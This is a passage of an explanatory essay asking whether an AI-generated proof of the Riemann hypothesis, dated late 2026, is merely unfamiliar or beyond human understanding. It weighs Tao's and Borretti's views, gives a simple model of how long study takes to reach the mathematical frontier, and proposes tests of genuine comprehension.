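Tao has also looked for ways to use AI to help people digest mathematics. In *An experimental AI-math challenge*, Tao (2026) invites people to explore new arguments about the zeros of functions related to Riemann's through their connection to another problem in number theory. The challenge is meant to improve human understanding rather than replace it. The number theorist who blogs as Persiflage is similarly hopeful, telling students in *Initial Thoughts on RH* (2026) that understanding is the goal and looking forward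 to learning more about the proof "as we collectively come to understand it".

### A frontier that moves away

In *Mathematics Without Mathematicians*, written in August 2026, three months before the Riemann proof, the programmer Fernando Borretti (2026) accepts that people could become students of the mathematics that AI discovers, but only for a while. Eventually, Borretti argues, getting from elementary mathematics to the newest results would take anyone more than a lifetime of study, "no matter how narrow their focus".

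This is a prediction of a practical limit, like that of the slow student who could understand every idea leading to a theorem but not learn them all in one career. Whether the prediction comes true depends on how fast AI adds material that a newcomer has to learn and how fast better explanations reduce the time needed to learn it. Suppose it takes 10 years of study to reach the frontier of some field. Each year AI adds material that would take another two years to learn, and then better explanations cut the total study time by 10%. After one year, reaching the frontier takes (10 + 2) × 0.9 = 10.8 years. The study time keeps growing, but more and more slowly, and never passes 18 years. If AI adds 20 years' worth of material each year instead, the study time is 27 years after one year, 42 after two and 56 after three, which is longer than most careers.

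Nobody knows the real figures. The number of new theorems is a poor guide, because a student can skip most of them, and one good definition can make a hundred old results unnecessary. The shortening of the Riemann proof from 17 million lines of code to 76,000 shows that machines can also help condense mathematics, but nobody has measured how much study time this saves.

Borretti also predicts that AI will teach mathematics better than people do. That would make the newest results quicker to learn, which counts against the prediction that nobody will be able to learn them. Borretti replies that there will be no audience for this teaching, because AI will use the new mathematics for science and engineering, and firms that wait for people to understand it will lose to firms that don't. Borretti may well be right that people will have little reason to learn the new mathematics, but this doesn't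 show that they would be unable to. Borretti concedes that the predictions sound more certain than they are, and that people can choose not to make themselves obsolete.

### Not yet explained, or beyond explanation

The Riemann proof was only two weeks old in early December 2026, so the lack of a full explanation is no evidence that none is possible. Evidence could come over the following years from the lists of steps that people still take on trust. Rubinstein's guide, for example, has thirteen unproved hypotheses. If mathematicians explain five of them next year and most of the rest the year after, the proof was only unfamiliar. But if one step stays on every list for decades while people explain equally long and technical steps around it, that step becomes a serious candidate for an idea beyond human understanding.

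The explanations also have to show real understanding. A person who understands why the square root of 2 is irrational can say why the same argument fails for the square root of 4. The Riemann proof allows a similar test. The Davenport–Heilbronn function resembles the zeta function in many ways, and its zeros also come in mirror-image pairs, but some of them have real parts other than ½. The proof must therefore fail somewhere when applied to this function. Mathematicians who understood the proof could find where it fails without asking an AI and say which property of the zeta function the other function lacks.

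Specialists might also be able to explain every step while nobody can see how the steps fit together. Alpöge's case shows how this could happen, since he supplied some of the main ideas but had not mastered the field in which Claude applied them. A few young mathematicians could test whether time was the obstacle by spending ten years learning all the fields involved. If they could then explain the ceiling in the first step and use the idea elsewhere, the obstacle was the time needed to learn those fields.

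Another possibility, which seems unlikely here, is that there is no idea to find because the ceiling holds only through a huge number of unrelated calculations. The same argument covers an infinite family of similar functions as well as the zeta function, and Axiom has already extended it further. Both would be surprising if the argument worked only by coincidence.

Alpöge has said he will do his best to understand the argument, simplify it and write it up properly. If he or anyone else succeeds, and can defend the account without Claude's help, then the proof was always one that humans could understand.
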